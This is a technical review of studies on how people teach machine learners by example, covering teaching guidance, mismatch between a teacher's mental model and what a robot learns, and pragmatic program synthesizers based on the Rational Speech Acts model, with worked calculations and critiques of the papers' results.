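If people's habits don't suit a particular machine, a developer can change the machine or instruct the people. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tried instruction, which they call *teaching guidance*. The guidance depends on how the machine learns but not on the particular rule being taught, so a developer can write it once for all users.

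In the first experiment, 160 online workers taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 features with two possible values, and only some of them mattered. An angry face, for instance, had to have slanting eyebrows and a downturned mouth. The robot kept every rule that was consistent with the examples and answered a question only if all those rules gave the same answer; otherwise it replied "Not sure".

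Half of the teachers got no advice, but knew that the best and most efficient teacher would earn a bonus. The other half got step-by-step instructions for the strategy that also works best for teaching a "house" made of paper shapes. They were to show two angry faces that differ in every irrelevant feature, then one near miss for each relevant feature. For a rule with two relevant features out of 16, this takes four examples. Without instructions, 17 of 80 teachers gave examples that identified the rule, and one of them used the fewest possible. With instructions, 41 of 80 did, and 17 of them used the fewest possible. After seeing as many examples as the best teaching set contained, the robot could correctly classify 82% of all faces if its teacher had instructions and 39% if not.

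Nearly half of the instructed teachers still failed to identify the rule. Most said they had no trouble with the instructions, so some made mistakes without noticing. The near misses caused the most difficulty, because people had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. An interface that stored earlier examples could make this easier.

In a second experiment, the advice was simply to make the angry faces very different from one another and the non-angry faces almost angry. This also helped, but less than the detailed steps, partly because people didn't know when to stop.

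The other two experiments used a learner that gives each new item the label of the most similar example it has seen. When people taught it to distinguish polar bears from other animals, similar advice made the first few examples more useful. The advantage disappeared by the end because there were only 50 pictures and people without advice eventually showed enough of them. When people taught it to recognise a drawn letter alpha, advice also improved final accuracy.

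The polar bear experiment shows how a teacher can follow good advice and still misjudge the learner. Several people chose a panda as an animal that is easy to confuse with a polar bear. A person may confuse the two, but this learner compared only the colours in the pictures, and by colour the panda wasn't close to a polar bear at all.

Cakmak and Thomaz note that the examples people gave without advice may well have been ideal for some other learner, and the same caution applies to the list experiment. Hocquette and colleagues deliberately gave no teaching advice, because spreadsheet users normally get none. A short instruction to vary the length of the lists, mix large and small numbers, and include lists that are almost in order would have addressed the failures they describe, though participants might not have followed it.

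### What the teacher thinks the machine has learned

The participant who gave two lists of four items would probably have added another example if she had seen the resulting program return the fourth item of a longer list. In the face experiment, 16 of the 80 teachers without instructions said they used the robot's answers to decide what to teach. Some of them tested a face first and taught it only if the robot replied "Not sure". Such feedback helps a teacher choose informative examples, but getting it takes time, and many systems don't provide it.

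Without reliable feedback, teachers may see learning where there is none. The robot in the graspability experiment learned nothing and only turned its gaze towards movement in the room, but the participants didn't know this. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies and compares when each robot updated its knowledge with when its teacher would have thought it did. In several studies, scripted movements and gaze were enough to make people adapt their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing, even though the robot never learned from them. Teachers may also miss learning that is taking place, because a robot can learn continuously before its behaviour visibly changes. The review is preliminary and based on a single reading list, so it provides little evidence of how common either error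 is.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, try to put a number on the mismatch. In their experiment, people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle with coloured shapes. In each round, the teacher showed three pieces and wrote down what they were meant to teach. The robot ignored the text and learned only from the pieces. Three blue pieces taught it "blue", for example, and three different shapes taught it that shapes should differ. A language model then matched the teacher's text to the list of possible concepts. The score for a round is

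mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

A round scores 1 if the robot learns nothing. It also scores 1 if the teacher wants to teach "large" but shows three small pieces, so that the robot learns "small".

The formula doesn't match one of the paper's own examples. A teacher intends to teach both "different shapes" and "different colours", but two of the three pieces are circles, so the robot learns only about colours. Richter and colleagues score this round 0.5, but their formula gives 0, because the only concept the robot learned was one the teacher intended. Dividing by the number of intended concepts instead would give 0.5. The difference matters for programming by example because users often believe that their examples have conveyed more than they did, and the formula as written doesn't count this mistake unless the learner learns nothing.

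The experiment had 150 participants in three equal groups, with up to 25 rounds each. One group received feedback based on the mismatch score and taught 80.9% of the concepts on average. A second group saw only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and taught 73.4%. A third group received neither kind of feedback and taught 68.3%. The first group's advantage over the third was clear, but its advantage over the second was barely significant on a one-sided test.

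Feedback on whether the robot had learned anything can mislead teachers, because it rewards them even when they have accidentally taught the wrong concept. The mismatch score avoids this problem, but it didn't make people feel they understood the robot better. On average, all three groups disagreed that they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, and the group with the mismatch score gave the lowest rating, 2.06 out of 5.

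A learner can also report what it has learned to the teacher. This can mislead the teacher if the learner sounds more certain than it is, so *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes that the learner also report its confidence. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, go further and have the learner estimate what the teacher believes about the learner.

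The participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. A rule might be that red cards go in the first bin, blue cards go in the second and green cards can go in either. The cards also differ in shape, number and fill, which gives 24 possible rules, and the first card always leaves 16 of them. A teacher who thinks only about colour may keep placing red and blue cards without ruling out that the rule is about shape. The learner looks for this pattern in the teacher's choices and, when it finds it, displays a message with what the teacher seems to want it to know and which other possibility is still open.

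The researchers analysed results from 30 people, who each taught this learner and two simpler ones that described their own uncertainty but did not model the teacher's beliefs. People's next card was significantly more informative, relative to the best card available, after the new kind of message than after a pair of messages from either simpler learner. They also rated the new feedback as more useful. But they didn't finish significantly faster or feel more confident that the learner had understood them, and the evidence that they needed fewer cards was weak. Callaghan and colleagues think this is partly because the task was simple, and many people found an adequate way to teach whichever learner they had.

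## Inferring the program from the way its examples were chosen

Few spreadsheet users will study how to teach a synthesizer, so developers have also tried to infer more from the examples people already give. One way is to give the synthesizer a model of how a teacher chooses examples. A *pragmatic synthesizer* ranks highest the program for which a helpful teacher would have chosen the user's examples, whereas a *literal synthesizer* treats all programs that fit the examples alike, regardless of why the user chose them.

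The word comes from *pragmatics*, the branch of linguistics that studies how people understand more than the literal meaning of a sentence. If a teacher says that some of her students passed an exam, listeners usually conclude that not all of them did, because otherwise she would have said "all".

### Glasses and a hat

In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank (2016) explain the *Rational Speech Acts* model with three cartoon faces: one with neither glasses nor a hat, one with only glasses, and one with both. A speaker who can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat" says "my friend has glasses". Two faces fit, but people tend to pick the one with only glasses, since a speaker who meant the other would have mentioned the hat. The model turns this intuition into a three-step calculation.

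1. A literal listener discards the faces that the sentence is false of and treats the others alike. "Glasses" gives the second and third faces a probability of 0.5 each, and "hat" gives the third face a probability of 1.
2. A speaker chooses each sentence in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give the right face. For the third face, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 0.5, so she says "hat" two-thirds of the time. For the second face, only "glasses" is true, so she always says it.
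3. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" compares how often the speaker would say it for each face, which is always for the second and a third of the time for the third. The second face therefore gets a probability of 0.75 and the third gets 0.25.

In the original experiment, reported in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) showed people sets of coloured shapes and asked them to place bets. One group of 206 people bet on which word, such as "blue" or "circle", a speaker would use for a particular object. Another group of 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group bet on which object the speaker meant by a word they didn't know, so their bets showed which objects stood out regardless of the word. Frank and Goodman used these bets as the prior.

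The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and at 0.99 with the second's. Some of those predictions were easy, because a word that is false of an object should get no bets. Without the predictions of 0% and 100%, the correlation for the second group was still 0.87. The prior alone did not predict that group's bets.

The reasoning could continue with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, and so on. Goodman and Frank report that in several experiments people did no better than chance when finding the answer required a further round of this reasoning. In a later experiment, about 15% of participants showed signs of deeper reasoning. Speakers in ordinary conversation also say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat", perhaps because they don't trust the listener to draw the inference.

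### The calculation for two cells

Pu and colleagues applied the model to programming by example, replacing the faces with programs and the sentences with examples. They call the three steps L0, S1 and L1, where L stands for listener and S for speaker.

- **L0**, the literal synthesizer, gives each of the n programs consistent with the examples D a probability of 1/n.
- **S1**, the informative teacher, has a program h in mind and gives one example at a time. She chooses each true example in proportion to the probability that L0 would give h after seeing it together with the earlier ones.
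- **L1**, the pragmatic synthesizer, gives each program a probability in proportion to the chance that S1 would have given exactly these examples for it: P_L1(h | D) ∝ P_S1(D | h).

The rule for S1 is the teaching formula of Shafto and colleagues with *a* equal to 1, applied to each example in turn. All programs start out equally plausible.

In the four-cell game, the teacher shows "cell 1 filled" and then "cell 2 filled". L0 gives each of the four consistent segments a probability of 0.25.

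To find L1's answer, suppose first that the teacher has segment 1–2 in mind. She can choose from four true examples, which are that cell 0 is empty, cell 1 is filled, cell 2 is filled, and cell 3 is empty. Each alone fits six of the ten segments, so they are equally good, and she begins with "cell 1 filled" a quarter of the time.

| Second example | Segments that remain | L0's probability for 1–2 | Chance that she picks it |
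|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 empty | 1, 1–2, 1–3 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Cell 2 filled | 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 | 1/4 | 0.3 |
| Cell 3 empty | 0–1, 0–2, 1, 1–2 | 1/4 | 0.3 |

The chance that she gives the two examples in this order is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The calculation assumes that she doesn't show cell 1 a second time.

Repeating these steps for the other three segments gives the remaining numbers. The products sum to 0.239, and dividing each product by that sum gives L1's probabilities.

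| Segment | Chance of "cell 1 filled" first | Chance of "cell 2 filled" next | Product | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0–2 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1–3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.051 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0–3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Segment 1–2 narrowly ranks first, which matches how Pu and colleagues expect a person to read the examples. Segment 0–2 would have ranked first if the learner had initially considered it just 13% more plausible.

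Segments 0–2 and 1–3 are mirror images, but their probabilities differ because of the order of the examples. After "cell 1 filled", a teacher with segment 1–3 in mind could show "cell 3 filled", which would leave only two segments. A teacher with 0–2 in mind has no second example that leaves fewer than three. Showing cell 2 instead therefore counts more heavily against 1–3. If the teacher had shown cell 2 first, the two probabilities would be swapped.

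### Why the lead is small

Two filled cells in the middle aren't a particularly good way to teach segment 1–2. The table of second examples shows that "cell 0 empty" would have been better. L1 ranks 1–2 first only because teachers of the longer segments would have had to pass up even better options to give these examples.

The absence of those better examples is weak evidence, because S1 often gives mediocre examples when a = 1, a setting Ho and colleagues call "probability matching". When a = 5, she rarely does, and the same calculation raises the probability of segment 1–2 from 0.31 to 0.68.

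Strong sampling, which assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the filled cells, gives the segment a probability of 0.47. This is higher than under L1, even though strong sampling doesn't assume a helpful teacher. L1 gives a lower probability because its teacher may also show empty cells, so she starts with four true examples for any segment, one for each cell. Under strong sampling, a shorter segment has fewer possible examples, which makes 1–2 four times as probable as the full row. Under L1, it is only 1.6 times as probable.

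If the teacher can show only filled cells, L1's probability for segment 1–2 rises to 0.65, even with a = 1, because a teacher with 1–2 in mind has no other pair to show, while a teacher with another segment in mind still has better pairs. A pragmatic synthesizer should therefore have its clearest advantage when users give only positive examples.

### Two robots and a grid of animals

Pu and colleagues tested the two synthesizers with people, using their language of 17,976 patterns on a seven-by-seven grid. Each cell contains a chicken or a pig in one of three colours, or a colourless pebble. A program specifies the whole pattern, often a ring of one animal around another, and an example gives the symbol in one cell.

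The 48 participants, recruited online, had to get two robots to recreate ten patterns by placing as few symbols as possible. The white robot was L0 and the blue one was L1, and participants used each for half of the task. After every symbol, the robot showed its best guess for the whole grid, and the participant kept placing symbols until the guess was right.

People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22). Based on the paper's regression, they averaged roughly 5.3 symbols with the pragmatic robot and 8.1 with the literal one. They also seemed to improve more with the pragmatic robot, going from about 6.0 symbols on the first pattern to 4.7 on the tenth, compared with about 8.3 to 7.9 with the literal robot, but this difference in improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. Seventy-seven percent of participants found the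 pragmatic robot easier, whichever robot they had used first.

Participants needed fewer examples with the pragmatic robot because, by their account, they could mark opposite corners and let it infer the pattern's size. With the literal robot, they had to place pebbles around the outside to show where the pattern ended. A corner symbol is consistent with many larger patterns, just as a filled cell 2 is consistent with a segment that reaches cell 3. L1 ranks those patterns lower because someone teaching a larger pattern would have been more likely to show something further out.

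Pu and colleagues also ran simulated teachers on the same patterns. People were statistically indistinguishable from S1, the teacher that L1 assumes, when they taught L1, but they needed significantly more symbols than S1 when they taught L0. Pu and colleagues conclude that people intuitively expect a pragmatic listener and struggle without one.

That is plausible, but part of it has a simpler explanation. S1 calculates exactly how many of the 17,976 patterns each symbol would leave. No person can do this, so people would do worse than S1 with a literal learner whatever they expected of it. S1's results were not significantly better with L1 than with L0, so the pragmatic synthesizer mainly helped people, who couldn't do the calculation.

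L0 is also a weak baseline because it has no preferences among consistent programs, whereas a real synthesizer such as FlashFill ranks them. Pu and colleagues therefore compared L1 with a third learner, whose hand-made prior favored patterns with fewer animals and, among those, patterns with fewer kinds of animal. (The formula in the paper gives more weight to patterns with more animals, which is presumably a slip.) L1 needed 3.34 symbols on average, and the learner with the prior needed 3.8.

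This gap of about half a symbol is much smaller than the gap of 2.8. The teacher in the comparison was S1, the ideal teacher L1 was designed for, and not a person, so the results don't show whether people would have done better with L1 or with the prior. With S1 as the teacher, a crude prior that someone could write in one line did nearly as well as L1. L1's advantage is that nobody had to write the prior or collect data on users.

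### Text patterns from positive examples

Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, moved the idea closer to practical use. Regular expressions are a notation programmers use to describe text patterns. The study's patterns described strings of 0s and 1s, where "0+" means one or more 0s, "1*" means zero or more 1s, and "[01]" means either digit.

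Positive examples alone are a serious problem for a literal synthesizer here, because the pattern "[01]*" matches every string of 0s and 1s, so no positive example can rule it out. More generally, positive examples of one pattern can't rule out another pattern that matches everything the first does.

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) illustrates how modelling the teacher helps, using the single example "01" and two patterns that match it. One pattern requires some 0s followed by exactly one 1, and the other some 0s followed by any number of 1s. L0 has no basis for choosing between them. L1 ranks the first higher, because a user who wanted the second would probably have shown a string without any 1s.

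Among strings of up to ten digits, the narrow pattern matches 9 and the wide one matches 55. If these were the only two patterns and the teacher gave one positive example, "01", L1 would assign the narrow pattern a probability of 0.92. Under strong sampling, the probability would be 0.86, because a random draw from 9 strings is more likely to be "01" than a random draw from 55. So the helpful-teacher explanation is correct, but most of the effect doesn't depend on the teacher being helpful.

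Vaithilingam and colleagues used 350 patterns, picked at random from 10,000 computer-generated ones, and all 2,047 strings of up to ten binary digits. They kept the sets this small because the calculation covers every pairing of a pattern with a string. Their 30 participants were nearly all graduate students, though 17 had less than a year's experience with regular expressions. All of them could give positive examples, but only half could also give negative ones. Each participant tried to convey the same four patterns to both a literal robot and a pragmatic one, without knowing which was which.

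The robot's current guess was always on the screen and changed as the participant added or deleted examples. When several patterns tied for the highest probability, the robot picked one at random. The researchers couldn't use the common rule of returning the shortest consistent program, because the literal robot would have returned "[01]*" every time.

| Examples allowed | Literal synthesizer | Pragmatic synthesizer |
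|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 29 of 60 tasks (48%) | 57 of 60 tasks (95%) |
| Positive and negative | 58 of 60 tasks (97%) | 59 of 60 tasks (98%) |

The paper's abstract gives the literal synthesizer's success with positive examples as 51%, which doesn't match the 29 of 60 tasks in the results.

With positive examples only, the literal robot could almost never narrow the choice to one pattern, because "[01]*" always remained a candidate. Most of its 29 successes must therefore have involved a lucky random pick. In 23% of these tasks, participants gave every positive example available to them and still failed.

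Negative examples closed the gap in success because participants could respond to a guess that was too broad by typing a string it wrongly matched. But this took more work. Across both conditions, participants gave the pragmatic robot a median of two examples per task and the literal one five, with means of 3.14 and 5.46. Those who were allowed to give negative examples still gave the pragmatic robot almost five times as many positive examples as negative ones. Several participants said negative examples were harder to think of, and 26 of the 30 preferred the pragmatic robot.

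In their comments, five participants blamed themselves for the literal robot's failures. One said, "I think I'm not adding very good examples". All five successfully conveyed the same pattern to the pragmatic robot, so they could give examples that were good enough for a different learner.

Six participants wanted to give the literal robot an example it had already seen. Some did so out of frustration, one to emphasise the example, and another because they expected the robot to learn something new from it. A literal synthesizer learns nothing from a repeated example, but a learner that assumes strong sampling would treat the repeat as evidence for a narrower pattern.

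The study shows that a synthesizer given only positive examples shouldn't choose at random among the patterns that fit, but not that it needs a model of a helpful teacher. A learner that assumed strong sampling would also have ranked "[01]*" near the bottom, and would have been the natural comparison. Neither Vaithilingam and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues tested such a learner on people.

### Reading examples that people had already given

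Participants in both studies watched the robot's guesses and could adapt to it. Ouyang and Frank tested the idea without this feedback. They took the examples of four text patterns that their teachers had written with no learner responding, and gave the complete sets to a literal learner and a pragmatic one.

Each learner chose among three regular expressions, the target and two similar patterns that the researchers had made up, because considering every possible expression would have been too difficult. When the target was text enclosed in square brackets, the alternatives were "begins with an opening bracket" and "ends with a closing bracket". When the target was exactly five digits, they were "any five characters" and "one or more digits".

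The literal learner favoured shorter expressions and tolerated some wrong labels, since the teachers had made a few mistakes. The pragmatic learner assumed that the teacher wanted the literal learner to find the right pattern but preferred to give few, short strings. To estimate which sets of examples such a teacher would consider, Ouyang and Frank used sets that people had written, including new ones collected for the made-up alternatives.

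The teacher who contrasted "[dog]" and "[cat]" with "dog" and "cat" gave examples that fit all three bracket patterns. If an expression's length is its number of characters, each alternative is two characters shorter than the target. The literal learner's prior then makes each alternative about 7.4 times as plausible as the target, which has a probability of only 0.06. A pragmatic learner can give the target a higher probability, because a teacher who meant "begins with an opening bracket" would probably have included a string with no closing bracket, such as "[dog".

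The pragmatic learner generally gave the correct pattern a higher probability than the literal learner did. In the case with the largest difference that Ouyang and Frank mention, the pragmatic learner gave it a probability of 0.8 and the literal learner 0.25, which is worse than guessing at random among three patterns. At worst, the two learners were about equal.

One of the settings where they were equal was a = 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues used in all their predictions. Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be stricter than this. The formula also offers an explanation. With a = 1, the pragmatic learner's probability for a pattern r after a correctly labelled set of examples c works out as

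P_L1(r | c) ∝ P_L0(r | c) × k(r)

where k(r) is a number that depends on the pattern but not on the examples. Modelling the teacher then amounts to adjusting the prior. If the adjustment is small, the two learners give similar answers. With a above 1, the formula also raises the literal learner's probabilities to a higher power, so each set of examples has more influence. Part of the improvement may come from this extra weight and not from recognising how people teach.

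Ouyang and Frank present the comparison as a proof of concept. It used only three candidates, and they chose the two wrong ones themselves. They also compared many settings on the same examples instead of fixing one in advance and testing it on new teachers. Still, this is the only one of the three experiments in which the examples came from people who had no learner to watch, and the way those people chose their examples carried usable information.

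### Random cells and random lists

Pu and colleagues found that people's examples were much better than random ones, even for the literal synthesizer. Hocquette and colleagues, however, found that people's examples of list functions were never significantly better than random and were sometimes worse. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in at least three ways.

Participants in the grid experiment saw the robot's guess after each symbol, could aim the next symbol at whatever was wrong, and stopped when the guess was right. The simulated random teacher placed its symbols without regard to the robot's guesses. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from correcting mistakes rather than from choosing good examples. The list participants had no such feedback. The text-pattern study suggests how much feedback can help, since people who could see the guesses and give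 negative examples succeeded in 58 of 60 tasks even with the literal robot.

The programs were also different. All 17,976 patterns are simple arrangements of symbols in a box. Someone who marks two corners has to rule out other boxes and arrangements, which she can easily imagine. The synthesizers in the list experiment also considered much stranger programs, such as the one that checked only whether the first item was less than 2.

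The third difference is that the random examples were poor in one experiment and excellent in the other. Suppose a grid pattern fills a three-by-three box. The other 40 of the 49 cells contain pebbles, so most random examples show a pebble. Five random cells include a particular pair of the box's opposite corners less than 1% of the time, but a person can mark both corners with her first two symbols.

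A random list, by contrast, is very informative. In the condition with lengths up to 100, two lists have the same length only about 1% of the time, so "return the item in position k" will rarely give the last item of both. But people like short, tidy lists, and if both lists have four items, "return the item in position 4" always gives the last item. Picking orderly examples therefore helps on the grid, where corners are informative, but hurts with lists, where it makes unintended programs fit by coincidence.

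No experiment has varied these three factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Showing participants in the list task a preview of the learned program's results would be a simple way to measure the effect of feedback. Hiding the robot's guesses in the grid task would also measure it, by removing feedback instead of adding it.

A pragmatic synthesizer wouldn't necessarily have helped the list participants either. Suppose the only two programs are "last item" and "fourth item", lists have one to ten different items, and "fourth item" applies only to lists with at least four. Like one of the real participants, the teacher gives two lists of four items. Both programs fit, so L0 gives each a probability of 0.5. A helpful teacher would rarely give this pair for either program, since a list of any other length would distinguish them. But a teacher of "last item" has ten lengths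 to choose from and a teacher of "fourth item" has only seven, so the teacher of "fourth item" is more likely to give this pair. L1 therefore gives "fourth item" a probability of 0.68. The participant meant "last item", so L1 does worse here than L0, which doesn't model the teacher.

The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that the teacher avoids repeating an ambiguous length, and the real participant repeated one. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a 2026 review of how people correct computer-made outlines in images, makes the general point that such a mismatch can remove the benefit of modelling the teacher. A model based on how people really write lists would give repeated short lengths a high probability, so it would not count the repetition as evidence against "last item".

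## Large program spaces and users who choose examples differently

Both user studies of pragmatic synthesizers used small languages, one with 17,976 grid patterns and one with 350 text patterns. Exact pragmatic inference soon becomes too slow as languages grow larger, because it compares every program with every example the teacher could have given.

### The cost of the exact calculation

Pu and colleagues give the cost of the straightforward calculation as

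O(|H|² |U| |D|²)

where |H| is the number of programs, |U| the number of possible examples and |D| the number of examples given. The notation means that the number of steps grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. L1 scores each of the |H| programs by the chance that S1 would have given each of the |D| examples. That chance depends on all |U| examples she could have given at that point, and for each of those, L0 has to check |H| programs against up to |D| examples. In the grid language, there are 343 possible examples (seven symbols in 49 cells), so three examples take about a trillion steps.

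Most of these steps contribute nothing to the result because they involve a program that doesn't fit an example. Pu and colleagues therefore store lists in advance of the programs that fit each example and the examples that are true of each program. The number of steps then depends on the lengths of the longest lists instead of on |H| and |U|. In the four-cell game, no example fits more than six of the ten segments, and four of the eight examples are true of each segment. For two given examples, this cuts the number of steps from 3,200 to 576. In the grid language, each pattern has one symbol per cell, so only 49 of the 343 examples are true of it. Listing the programs helps less when an example fits most of them, as a pebble in a corner does.

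The amount of computation still grows with the square of the number of programs, which grows exponentially with program length. The text patterns of 0s and 1s are chains of parts chosen from 12 possible parts, so each additional part multiplies the number of patterns by up to 12 and the computation by up to 144. Pu and colleagues say that their method can't handle languages with too many programs to list, which include most useful languages.

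### Treating the parts of a program separately

Nine choices define a grid pattern: the four edges of its box, the thickness of the outer ring, the animal in the ring, the symbol inside it, and two colour settings. In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) ran the pragmatic calculation on each choice as if it were independent of the others. The nine choices have only 45 options in total.

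1. For each option, such as "left edge in column 2", the system finds the share of consistent programs that use it. This share takes the place of L0's probability.
2. It works out how often a teacher who wanted to convey only that option would give each example.
3. From these frequencies, it calculates a probability for each option, as L1 does for whole programs.
4. It multiplies the probabilities to score complete programs, goes through them from the highest score down, and returns the first one that fits the examples. It gives up after 50 programs.

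In the four-cell game, a segment is defined by its left and right ends. After "cell 1 filled" and "cell 2 filled", the left end can be cell 0 or 1, the right end can be cell 2 or 3, and all four combinations fit. Steps 2 and 3 then give segment 1–2 a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.31 in the exact calculation. The probability is higher because the method models a separate teacher for each end. A teacher who only had to convey that the left end is cell 0 would probably have shown that cell 0 is filled, since that example alone identifies the left end.

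The approximation works best when the examples are informative. After a vague example such as "cell 0 empty", the left end can be cell 1, 2 or 3, and so can the right end, but not in every combination. Multiplying the separate probabilities assigns 14% of the total probability to segments that end before they begin. Vaduguru and colleagues also found this pattern in the grid language, where the factored synthesizers did about as well as the exact ones with examples from S1, the ideal teacher, but both did poorly with random examples.

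Vaduguru and colleagues also replayed the examples that people had given to the literal robot in Pu and colleagues' study. The factored literal synthesizer identified more patterns than the exact literal one. Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that people convey a pattern one part at a time, for instance by choosing a symbol to mark one edge. A simpler explanation is that the exact version has no preference among consistent programs, while the factored version ranks combinations of common options first. After "cell 0 empty", the factored version gives segment 1–3 a probability of 0.25, while the exact version gives each of the six remaining segments 0.17. Another sensible prior might have helped as much.

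The factored pragmatic synthesizer did worse than the exact one on the examples people had given to the pragmatic robot. Step 1 also still went through every program in the language. In a larger language, a neural network would have to estimate the shares, and the pragmatic version that used such a network did worse again. Vaduguru and colleagues suspect that the network's errors accumulate when the system multiplies the parts.

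### Turning the inference into one ranking

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* does the slow computation before any user gives examples. For every program in the language, S1 picks the best first example, then the best second one, and so on. After each example, L1 ranks the programs that fit the examples so far, and the system stores that ranking.

The next step is to combine all these rankings into one. The simpler of two methods starts with the programs in random order. It repeatedly takes two programs from a stored ranking and swaps them in the overall order if that order disagrees with the stored ranking, until the rate of swaps settles. The other method trains a small neural network to give higher scores to programs that L1 ranked higher. When a user gives examples, an ordinary synthesizer finds programs that fit, and the system returns the one ranked highest overall.

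The result is a prior like the one in FlashFill, but derived from a model of teaching. Although it ignores which examples the user chose, the paper proves that it ranks programs exactly as L1 does when there is only one example. Suppose the example fits n programs that were equally plausible at the start. L0 gives each a probability of 1/n. S1 would give this example for a program h with probability (1/n) / Z(h), where Z(h) is the sum of L0's probabilities for h over all the examples that are true of h. When L1 compares two programs that fit, 1/n cancels out, so the one with the smaller Z ranks higher, whatever the example was. In the four-cell game, segment 1–2 has the smallest Z, at 0.67, so L1 ranks it first after any single example that fits it.

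One ranking may not be enough when there are several examples. For instance, L1's choice between segments 0–2 and 1–3 depends on whether the teacher shows cell 1 or cell 2 first, so any fixed ranking will be wrong in one of these cases.

The paper measured the loss by replaying people's examples from the two earlier studies, one at a time, to each synthesizer. The table gives the share of interactions in which the synthesizer ever guessed the target.

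| Examples replayed | Literal (L0) | Exact pragmatic (L1) | Ranking from swaps | Ranking from a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, given to the literal robot | 64% | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| Grid, given to the pragmatic robot | 15% | 92% | 50% | 87% |
| Text, given to the literal robot | 28% | 88% | 82% | 35% |
| Text, given to the pragmatic robot | 13% | 82% | 68% | 28% |

In each language, one of the two rankings kept most of L1's advantage while running more than 100 times faster, but it was a different ranking each time, so a developer would have to try both. The paper suggests that the neural network needed the larger grid language to learn scores that generalise.

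Eight people also used a ranking-based robot live, with 3,500 text patterns, ten times as many as in the earlier study and too many to run L1 while someone waits. Each tried to convey four patterns to this robot and to a literal one. They succeeded in 94% of tasks with the ranking robot (30 of 32) and 66% with the literal one (21 of 32). The preparation still requires exact inference over the whole language, so the method can handle larger languages, but their size is still limited.

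### Training a teacher and a learner on each other's output

There are far too many regular expressions over ordinary text for any of these calculations. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) replaced the teacher and the learner with two small language models, a method they call PRAX.

Both models first train on 100,000 random regular expressions, each with three sets of randomly generated examples. The learner model is trained to infer the expression from the examples, and the teacher model is trained to produce examples that are true of an expression. Training then continues in rounds, each with about 1,000 new expressions. For each expression, the teacher model proposes candidate examples, and the learner model proposes other expressions that the target might be confused with. The system records in a small table which candidates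 fit which expressions, applies the L0 and S1 steps to that table alone, and keeps the example that S1 rates highest. It repeats this to build up a set of examples. Both models then train on the sets collected so far, so the teacher model proposes more informative examples in the next round and the learner model learns to infer expressions from examples chosen this way.

Once trained, the learner model no longer needs the pragmatic calculation. It generates 500 expressions from the user's examples, discards those that don't fit them, and returns the most probable of the rest. When someone gave a single string, a 4 followed by a long run of As, the model trained only on random examples returned "4 and at least one A". The PRAX model returned "4 and at least two As", which was correct. A user who wanted to allow "4A" would probably have shown it.

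Eleven people tested three versions of the learner model on 340 expressions in total, giving up to ten examples for each. The version trained on random examples found the target in 43% of cases, and PRAX found it in 66%. The third version, trained on random examples and then on 400 sets written by people, reached 59%, which is within the margin of error of PRAX. Examples generated by a model of teaching were therefore about as useful for training as the 400 human-written sets. However, Vaduguru and colleagues used 40 further human-written sets to choose which round's model to keep. Longer training of the initial model didn't explain the improvement, since PRAX still improved on a better-trained initial model.

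### When the user isn't teaching

All three approximations assume that the user picks examples to help the learner. A system can mistakenly treat someone as a teacher when she is just doing her task, or it can fail to recognize that she is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the first mistake never gives a better result than the second when the person and the robot want the same outcome.

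Let H0 be a person who just does the task, and R0 the robot that responds best to her. H1 is a teacher, who does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, and R1 is the robot that responds best to H1. If U measures how good the outcome is, then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best one for its own kind of person. The middle step follows from the definition of H1.

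Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build the literal robot, R0. However, their ranking compares outcomes across different kinds of users, and a designer can choose the robot but not the users. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the pragmatic robot succeeds 95% of the time with users who teach and 65% with those who don't, while the literal robot succeeds 80% and 70% of the time. These numbers fit the ranking, but if half of the users teach, the pragmatic robot averages 80% and the literal one 75%. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice whenever more than a quarter of users teach.

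Their experiment is stronger evidence for caution. They used the paths across coloured tiles from Ho and colleagues' second experiment, where one group was showing the task and the other was just doing it. A literal robot assumed that people were doing the task, and a pragmatic robot assumed that they were teaching it. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse than the literal one with people who were only doing the task. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't significant. It did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

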